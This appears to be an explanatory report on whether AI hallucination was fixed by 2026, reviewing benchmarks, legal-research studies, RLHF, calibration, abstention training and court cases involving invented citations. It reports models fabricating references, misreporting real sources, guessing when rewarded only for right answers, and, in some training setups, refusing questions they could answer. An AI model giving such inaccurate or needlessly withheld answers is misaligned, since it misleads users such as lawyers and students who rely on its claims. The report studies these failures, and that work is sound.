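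The removal of easy questions provides some direct evidence of how error rates changed. Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Apart from the 600 published questions, it must have dropped at least 2,400, apparently because they were no longer difficult for models. Eleven months earlier, it had considered those questions so hard that only an expert would know the answers. Errors had nearly disappeared on a large part of the material, and those that remained were concentrated in more obscure facts, as Bender had predicted in 2023.

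How often a model declines to answer on one test is a poor guide to how often it will decline on another. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, left three quarters of SimpleQA's questions unanswered and got 20% wrong. On AA-Omniscience it failed to give a full answer to only 18% and got 65% wrong, even though the prompt encouraged it to abstain. A user could not have predicted from either figure how often it would guess about a train timetable or a tax rule.

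The best model also varied by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so the scores could understate how often models make errors about other places.

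The test may also be easier than everyday use in one respect. Each answer is only a date, a name or a number, while a reply to an everyday request for advice or a biography contains many claims, each of which could be false.

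## How often do models still err when they have documents or search?

In March 2024 Huang said hallucination was solvable if the AI would do research before it answered. To do this, the model has to find a source that contains the answer and then report it accurately. Summarizing a supplied text involves only the second step.

### Summaries of a supplied text

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a company's own documents, has run a leaderboard since 2023 that tracks how often models hallucinate when summarizing articles. Vectara gives each model a set of articles and asks for a short summary of each. HHEM, a model Vectara built to detect hallucinations, then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for how well the article supports it. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara reports refusals to summarize separately and doesn't count them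 toward this rate.

On the original set of 1,000 articles, GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate in November 2023, at 3%, while one of Google's PaLM models had 27%. By the spring of 2025 the lowest rate was 0.7%, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Vectara had replaced its detector in between, so part of the fall may be due to the new detector. By late 2025 the leading models' rates were so close that the test could barely rank them.

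Vectara then switched to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include law, medicine and finance. It classes about half of them as highly complex, including a passage from a technical manual on how a chip's pins determine the way a device starts up. On this set the lowest rate was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Rates rose because the articles and the prompt had changed, not because the models had become worse at summarizing. Rates were higher on complex articles than on simple ones.

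Gemini 3 Pro had more knowledge than any earlier model on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, but this evidently didn't help it stick to a source text, and may even have hurt. Vectara's prompt forbids the model to infer anything or use what it already knows. A capable model may be more inclined to add a sensible inference or a familiar fact, which breaks the rules of the test even if many readers would welcome it.

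Longer articles also lead to longer summaries, since the prompt allows a summary up to a fifth of the article's length. A longer summary is more likely to contain an error, even if the model's error rate per sentence stays the same.

The detector makes mistakes too. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that detectors like HHEM perform poorly on a difficult set of hand-checked summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes work at Vectara and proposes a replacement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds retrieved text to a model's input.) Before rating a summary, the new judge is given other models' summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. Its verdicts agree with human ones much more often.

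Detector errors matter most when real hallucinations are rare. If, hypothetically, 3% of a model's summaries contained a hallucination, a detector that caught 90% of those but also flagged 5% of the sound summaries would report a rate of 7.6%, more than twice the true one. A detector that missed most hallucinations would report too low a rate, so the very low rates of early 2025 do not prove that the models hardly ever strayed from the text.

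Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the harder test ends by recommending both. The articles are private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from repeating the test.

### Google's FACTS tests

Google DeepMind (2024), itself a model developer, launched FACTS Grounding, a set of 1,719 examples that tests whether a model's answers are supported by a supplied document. The answers must also be detailed enough to satisfy the user's request, so a model can't do well by saying very little. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 83.6%.

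A second version of that test is now one of the four in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. GPT-5.2 led the test in March 2026 with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Google had replaced the models that judge the answers, so the lower top score isn't evidence of a decline. The score is the share of whole answers that pass, and a single sentence can make an answer fail, so 76.2% doesn't mean that 24% of GPT-5.2's statements were unsupported.

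Another of the four tests lets the model use a search tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on that test, 85.6%, and on the test of answering from memory, 78.9%. The two tests use different questions, so the seven-point gap doesn't measure how much search helps. Google made both the tests and the top-scoring model. As a safeguard, Google DeepMind (2025) keeps some of the questions private and leaves the testing to Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions that Google also owns.

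### Short questions with search

SimpleQA measures more directly what search adds. GPT-4o answered 38% of its questions correctly from memory. A version of GPT-4o with search got 90% right, and GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 95.1%, according to Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*. About 3% of the questions have defects, so there is little room left to improve. These scores are the best evidence for Huang's remedy. Looking up the answer nearly always works when a question has one short answer and a web page states it.

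Search helps less when the results are poor. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, off-topic or unhelpful pages. On the hardest set, models without reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, got almost nothing right. But Pham and colleagues built that set from questions such models fail, so the result doesn't show how often people ask questions like these.

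### Legal research tools in 2024

Lawyers were among the first customers for products that search before they answer. Several companies advertised that their tools avoided hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised legal citations free of them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4 without a legal database did worse, so looking up the law helped, but the tools still fell well short of what the advertising suggested.

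These products are now old, so the study is weak evidence about their successors, but its definition of hallucination is still useful. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support what it said. A tool can therefore hallucinate even when every case it cites is real, and a promise of hallucination-free citations may mean only that the cases exist.

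### False references and unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard around the difference between false references and unsupported claims. A false reference is a citation to a source that doesn't exist, or one with the details wrong. An unsupported claim is a statement that the cited source, real or not, doesn't back up. In their example, a model cites the right paper for SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues, but says that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers should not change over time.

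The test has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford study. Half of the research questions are based on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with 5 to 30. The medical questions are based on published treatment guidelines. Another language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

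An automatic judge then checks the claims one at a time. It searches for the cited source, reads the full text, including PDF files, and checks separately whether the reference is right and whether the text supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the questions in each of these three fields and checked five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per model and field.

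Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checks them for software packages, functions and settings that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole reply. The average across the four fields therefore combines a share of claims from the other three fields with a share of replies from programming.

The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues ran both with and without search.

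| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Without search, GPT-5.2 had the lowest average rate, at 53.8%, and the small GPT-5-nano averaged 85.1%.

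The hallucination rate rose with search in two of eight cases, GPT-5.2 in law and Claude Opus 4.5 in programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance. With 1,500 claims in each condition, two rates near 35% can easily differ by three points by chance, and with 600 programming replies, two rates near 27% can differ by five. The real uncertainty is larger, because claims from the same conversation tend to fail together. GPT-5.2's rate in law also varied between 25.7% and 33.5% depending on how much reasoning effort Fan and colleagues allowed it, and was highest at the middle setting. So the results don't show that search does harm, but search did fail to help in two of the eight cases, which is surprising for a remedy that was supposed to end the problem.

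### What search repairs

Search got rid of most false references. On research questions, the share of claims with a false reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

These two kinds of failure overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the rate of false references from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source but misreport it. For Claude without search, that is about 45 claims in 100 (84.0 − 38.6).

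| Per 100 claims on research questions | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reference | 28 | 6 | 39 | 7 |
| Real source, unsupported claim | 47 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Real source, supported claim | 25 | 47 | 16 | 70 |

The middle row hardly changed for GPT-5.2. With search, the model cited far more real papers but still misreported the contents of nearly half of them. Claude misreported about a quarter of the real sources it cited when it had search, compared with three quarters without search.

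A model can misreport a real source because it has not read the relevant part. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may therefore have only the title, the abstract and a few lines from the search engine. If the user asks about a detail of the method, it can respond that it couldn't check, or write something typical of such papers and attach the citation. Claude cited encyclopedias and similar pages much more often than GPT-5.2, which tended to cite research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains most of the difference between the two models, because encyclopedia pages are easy to open and present facts plainly.

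A model's memory has a similar weakness. The title of a well-known paper appears all over the web, while the details of its fourth experiment may appear only in the paper itself, so a model can learn that the paper exists without learning what it found. Having the full text doesn't guarantee a faithful answer either, as Vectara's results show. The retrieved text makes an accurate answer more likely, but the model still draws on everything else it has learned, and ordinary generation doesn't include a step that checks the finished sentence against the text.

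False references are easier to catch than unsupported claims. A user can discover a false reference by trying to open it, and the invented cases that lawyers have submitted to courts came to light in much the same way. To catch an unsupported claim, the user has to find the relevant passage in the source and read it. Search therefore removes most of the errors that are easy to spot but leaves many that are harder to spot.

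### Errors in later turns

In law, research and medicine, the models hallucinated more in the second and third turns than in the first. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation and influence later answers. Sinha and colleagues measured the same effect with running totals. As evidence, Fan and colleagues counted how many false references from the first turn reappeared later on research questions. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model (16 of 433) to 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

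That is evidence of copying, but it is weaker than the evidence from the errors Sinha and colleagues planted. Most false references did not come back, so repetition alone can't account for many of the later errors. Follow-up questions also tend to require more detail, and these models do worst on details. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to users starting with a request to build something and then moving on to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. If they are right, more demanding questions could raise the rate in other subjects.

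### How far the rates apply to ordinary use

On HalluHard, a true statement with the wrong source attached still fails, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the model's statements are false. That standard is fair for a lawyer or a student, who needs the source as well as the fact, but it is stricter than the one most people apply when they ask a chatbot something.

The automatic judge is also imperfect. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 97% of the references but only 87.9% of the contents. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the contents, so some claims are hard to judge. Assuming the judge's disagreements with the students were equally common across the test, Claude's 30% would be about 18% if they were all false alarms and about 42% if they were all misses.

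Fan and colleagues also chose subjects on which models were likely to fail. They explain that older tests had become too easy, citing LongFact, a test on well-documented topics where the GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% even without browsing. In a smaller experiment with 350 short questions about papers and artworks, models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented than when it was real but obscure. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes obscure facts as a "dangerous middle zone", in which a model has seen just enough to attempt an answer and fills in the rest with likely details. A question about a local court ruling or a little-known drug trial is more likely to fall in that zone than one about a famous person or a common illness.

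OpenAI, which sells GPT-5.2, reports far lower error rates for ordinary use. Aigazine, citing the company's system card, reports that 0.8% of the GPT-5.2 reasoning model's claims were incorrect on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. On HalluHard, the same model's rate was 38% with search. Both figures can be right because OpenAI counted false claims on everyday subjects, while HalluHard counted claims without proper support on subjects chosen for their difficulty.

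Even at the lower figure, a larger share of answers contain an error, because an answer usually contains several claims. In December 2025, the later of Suleyman's two possible deadlines, OpenAI found at least one major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. That is nearly six times the 1% error rate below which people could reasonably stop checking answers.

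## Did the expected remedies work?

The optimists expected human feedback to teach models not to make things up. They also thought that models already carried a usable signal of their own uncertainty, that developers could train them to say "I don't know", and that larger models that reasoned before answering would know more and make fewer mistakes. Each of these helped with part of the problem. Rewarding abstention has the clearest evidence behind it, though it also leads models to withhold some answers they would have got right. Human feedback and reasoning can increase guessing if a wrong answer earns the same reward as "I don't know".

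### Human feedback

Sutskever based his hope on the argument that pretraining already teaches a model what it needs to know about the world, but that its outputs are worse than they could be. In the transcript published as Coconote's *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*, he compares human feedback on those outputs to telling the model "don't do this again" whenever one is inappropriate or nonsensical. This could work well when a model has learned the truth but still outputs something false. It is a poor way to supply facts the model never learned, though it might teach the model to respond that it doesn't have the answer.

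When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reporter asked Sutskever how the company had reduced hallucination. "We just teach it not to hallucinate," he replied (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). His colleague Jakub Pachocki partly credited the model's size and the amount of text it had learned from. Another colleague, Ryan Lowe, described about six months of further training, which included human feedback, extra examples of accurate answers and conversations that GPT-4 itself had generated. Since OpenAI changed all of these together, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 doesn't show how much human feedback contributed.

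The *GPT-4 Technical Report* does give results from before and after RLHF for one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model can tell true statements from popular falsehoods, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF, but much better afterward. The gain could be inflated if any of the questions appeared in the feedback data, which OpenAI didn't check. TruthfulQA also favors RLHF as a remedy, because a model often already has the information it needs to reject a common misconception.

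In a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, explained why other false statements are harder to remove. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* describes the lecture series, and The Decoder reports his argument in detail. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. Suppose one example asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "sci-fi". If the model learned this in pretraining, the example teaches it to state what it knows. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the model has never come across the film, this example teaches it to guess, even though the answer is correct. Training on wrong answers can instead lead the model to withhold information it has.

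The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts a particular model has learned. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, since those answers contain many facts the small model lacks.

Developers can add training examples in which the answer expresses doubt, challenges a false premise or admits a mistake. These teach a model how to express doubt but not when, because they are the same whether or not the model knows the answer. Schulman thought reinforcement learning could teach it when, because the reward depends on whether the model's own answers are right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and expressing doubt scores zero, training pushes the model to express doubt on questions it would get right less than half the time.

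OpenAI's reward model, trained on human feedback, could rank two answers but gave no useful signal of how much better or more accurate the preferred one was. This problem was worst for long answers, which may contain one false detail among dozens of true ones. The people comparing answers often couldn't check a claim, so the method rewarded what Schulman called "what's convincing, what sounds right".

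A later experiment supports his doubts. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried ordinary RLHF, among other methods, on two small open models that answered questions from memory on four tests. With RLHF, the average error rate rose from 61% to 63% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and from 53% to 58% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This is one version of RLHF on two small models, so it doesn't contradict the gains that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT and GPT-4, but it shows that learning from preferences can fail to reduce guessing.

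Human feedback was not the complete cure for hallucination that Sutskever thought likely. LeCun had predicted this, and according to Turing Post's summary of his view, developers would need to address the underlying architecture. Schulman's account explains the failure without implying that the architecture must change. If the reward is at fault, developers can change it and keep the autoregressive model.

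### Calibration

Habib based his forecast on how well calibrated models are before they are trained on human preferences. According to Fortune, he said such a model's confidence "correlates really well" with whether its answers are true.

The best-known evidence at the time was a pair of graphs in the GPT-4 report. For multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI compared the probability the model gave each option with how often options given that probability were correct. The match was close before post-training and much worse afterward. But results from the same month looked more hopeful. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used questions from US medical licensing exams. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. The paper suggested that calibration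 might improve with scale.

A model's confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions, where one token contains the whole answer, than on open questions, where it can word the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris". For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 such experiments on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters, using questions from two mathematics sets, a trivia set and SimpleQA.

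Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this as a side effect of learning to predict text, since correcting a mismatch between confidence and accuracy improves the predictions. The explanation applies only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up giving a particular answer.

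Post-training often worsened calibration, usually by making models overconfident, but the effect depended on the method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The pretrained version and one trained further to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version then optimized on preferences was badly overconfident. Writing out reasoning steps also worsened calibration in mathematics, even in pretrained models, because they can't predict at the start which answer the steps will lead to. These models were underconfident, since their most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

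Calibration didn't improve with capability among the pretrained models that answered directly. That goes against the suggestion in the medical paper but supports Habib's diagnosis, although he spoke of asking a model how confident it is. Nakkiran and colleagues instead measured agreement among 50 answers, which a user who sees only one answer can't observe.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to train reasoning models, can cause the same damage. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more accurate but more confident when it was wrong. On problems from a math competition, the paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

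Developers can include calibration in the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method from researchers at MIT in which the model states a confidence q with each answer and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². With a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. Since p² rises with p, the model also still gains from being right more often.

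A common alternative to the squared penalty adds the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This can favor a wrong answer over an honest attempt. If a model has an even chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while an answer sure to be wrong earns about zero if the stated confidence is near 0%. The squared penalty removes this incentive because an honest attempt never has an expected reward below zero.

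Other methods try to recover the signal without such labels. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token probabilities as the reward, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version without changing the parameters.

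These successes are mostly on questions with one checkable answer. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a calibration penalty requires the correct answer, which developers usually lack for open-ended text. Improving calibration can also lower accuracy, as the existing methods did in the comparisons in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*.

Habib was therefore largely right about where the signal was and what damaged it, but too hopeful about how soon developers would preserve it. In September 2026, seventeen months after his deadline, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still said that standard post-training harms calibration, because developers optimize what they measure and generally don't measure calibration. It also cited a finding that chatbots are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than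 when a user supplies it. The following month, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly attributed the harm to human feedback, which rewards confident-sounding text whether or not it is correct.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

Even a well-calibrated model has to act on its uncertainty, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows one way this can go wrong. The company's researchers traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declines to answer by default, because a group of features that is active for any question pushes it to say that it has too little information. When the question mentions someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this default and the model answers.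 It declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, because nothing suppresses the default.

When the researchers then directly switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Claude quite consistently answered that he plays chess. The same failure can happen without intervention if Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. Recognizing the name suppresses the refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer. This fits HalluHard's results, where models declined to answer more often about invented items than about real but obscure ones.

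The evidence comes from short prompts to one small model, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. But Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a related failure in ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that have no definite answer, or whose supporting text lacks the answer. Just before the model produced its first token, they compared its score for the most likely token to begin an answer with its score for the most likely token to begin an abstention. The difference correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer.

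Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, that difference was also higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one of Google's Gemma models. Parts of the network in earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and parts in later layers reduced it too little. Amplifying the later parts, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the unsupported answers. A small separate program that read the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, and made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions.

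The two mechanisms differ because Claude refuses by default, while these models start with a push to answer. In both, the error can occur even though the network contains some sign that it lacks the answer. This supports Habib's and Schulman's belief that the network contains a signal that training can use.

### Training models to abstain

The simplest method is imitation. Developers ask a model each training question many times, then train it to answer "I don't know" to the questions it never gets right. Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question. They also tried reinforcement learning with a three-level reward like Schulman's, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

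The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Suppose one answer is an abstention and another is false. If every answer except a right one gets −1, the two score the same and the model learns nothing from comparing them. With the three-level reward, the abstention scores higher than the false answer and becomes more likely. If a third answer is right, it scores higher than the abstention, so training discourages abstaining on questions the model can sometimes answer.

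The table gives averages over four tests without search, as percentages of all questions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 23 | 61 | 16 | 32 | 53 | 15 |
| Reward for right answers only | 29 | 71 | 1 | 37 | 63 | 0 |
| Imitation of "I don't know" | 10 | 11 | 79 | 20 | 34 | 47 |
| Three-level reward | 19 | 13 | 69 | 31 | 21 | 49 |

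Rewarding only right answers made both models more accurate, but they almost never declined to answer, so they also gave more wrong answers. Imitation reduced errors but taught the models to decline many questions they could have answered. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than three quarters for Qwen and by about three fifths for Llama. Compared with the accuracy-only reward, it prevented about six wrong answers for every right answer lost with Qwen, and seven or eight with Llama.

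Whether this is a good trade-off and whether −1 is the right penalty both depend on what the model is used for. Even after the best training, about 40% of the answers that each model did give were still wrong, down from 73% for Qwen and 62% for Llama.

The reward for abstaining is hard to set. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information before they answer. An agent trained from scratch with a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining ended up abstaining 99.9% of the time. A plausible reason is that an untrained agent seldom finds the right answer, so it earns more on average by abstaining. Agents that had first learned from examples avoided this collapse, but larger rewards for abstaining then made their answers more reliable while leaving far fewer questions answered correctly.

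*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. But *KARL* (2026) describes unnecessary refusals and lost accuracy as persistent faults of existing methods.

A bare refusal may also be unhelpful when the question is incomplete. *Abstain-R1* (2026) cites the "hallucination tax", in which a model invents a missing condition to finish a problem. Its remedy is to reward the model for declining and then explaining what is missing.

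Among commercial models, the clearest case of successful abstention training is still gpt-5-thinking-mini, which made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA by declining about half the questions. As Kalai and colleagues note, OpenAI states in its published rules for its models that indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic calls Claude's training against hallucination relatively successful, though imperfect. Rewarding models for abstaining therefore worked. Optimists can fairly say that it needed no new architecture. Skeptics can answer that people who were promised a fix did not expect a model that avoids errors by declining half the questions.

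### Larger models and reasoning

Pachocki's explanation for GPT-4 was that a larger model trained on more text gets more facts right. Scaling up in this way did reduce errors, but slowly. When answering from memory, the more accurate models of 2026 make fewer errors than those of 2024, mainly because they have learned more facts. Some still guess on most questions whose answers they haven't learned.

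A model with more knowledge isn't automatically better at judging the limits of that knowledge. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer a question in the language, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to determine whether it has enough. The evidence on size is mixed. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, larger models in each family were generally better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, but the researchers also cite large evaluations in which neither scale nor longer reasoning reliably made models abstain when they should.

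Greater ability can also lead a model to make more claims per answer, so the number of false claims can rise even as their share falls. If an answer grows from 10 claims to 20 while the share of false claims falls from 5% to 3%, the average number of false claims per answer rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

OpenAI's explanation for o3's setback on PersonQA, that the model made more claims overall, is of this kind, but it accounts for only part of the change. About 25% of o1's answers were wrong. At that error rate, o3's 92 answers per 100 questions would have included about 23 errors instead of 33. The roughly 10 extra errors are what one would expect if o3 attempted questions that o1 had sensibly declined. OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini, that a smaller model has less knowledge, accounts for its fewer right answers. But a model with less knowledge could also abstain more, and o4-mini abstained much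 less than o1.

Rewarding only right answers would produce this pattern. In the experiment by Wei, Yang and colleagues, doing so raised both accuracy and errors and eliminated abstention. Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis of why models guess also applies to reasoning models. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the o3 results, so this explanation is inferred from other models and has not been established for o3.

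Writing out reasoning steps cannot recover a fact that the model never learned, and it can give the model more chances to reason its way to a plausible guess.

The setback doesn't show that reasoning makes models hallucinate. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model also reasons before answering, and it abstained far more often than o3 or o4-mini. Reasoning worked early as a remedy for calculation errors, but it helped with missing facts only when developers also trained the model to stop guessing. Forecasts based on greater capability alone had left out that condition.

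## Do people still run into hallucinations in daily use?

Altman's forecast that by mid-2025 "we won't still talk about these" was wrong if taken literally. Courts have written about hallucinations far more often since then than before. As late as November 2026, the ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, profiled Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of such court decisions (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

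But how much people talk about hallucinations doesn't show how often models are wrong. Court records, surveys of models' answers about the news, and developers' own tests each show part of what users encounter.

### Invented citations in court

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A single decision may cover many false citations, and it may impose no penalty. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), the legal website LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

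The table gives the American entries by year. The first row comes from *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026). The second comes from Vaquill (2026), a seller of legal data that downloaded Charlotin's file in October.

| US decisions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 by 27 July |
| Involving a lawyer | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 by 10 October |

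By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American ones, so most of these errors came from people without legal training or access to the databases lawyers use to check citations.

Press reports in June 2026 put the worldwide number of cases at about 1,600. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP article, counts 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States. Charlotin's database listed a similar 1,522 cases worldwide at the end of May, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 1,058 American ones in his data at the start of June. The two main legal research services, Lexis and Westlaw, attach their own warnings to decisions that discuss suspected inventions. On 5 June, Lexis had 889 such warnings and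 Westlaw 797, somewhat fewer than Charlotin's count but of the same order.

AFP also describes a typical sanction. In May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. of Louisiana found that seven quotations in a motion a lawyer had written with Claude were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. A law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer had asked Claude to correct the errors, then filed the result without reading it. The judge granted part of the motion but fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal work.

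Judges have made the same mistake. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The judge had issued an order, drafted by a law clerk using an AI tool, that cited a nonexistent decision, included made-up extracts from a statute and attributed declarations to fictitious people.

### Is the number still accelerating?

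The worldwide total has kept growing, but at a steady pace since December 2025. The first two totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin and the last from Vaquill.

| Date | Cases worldwide | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
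| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

This doesn't show that the problem has leveled off. The database relies partly on tips from readers, and the pace may reflect how many decisions Charlotin and his contributors can process. The dates also show when he had listed the cases, and courts may have decided some of them months earlier.

The database certainly misses cases. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives three likely reasons. Many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention many of those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in searchable databases.

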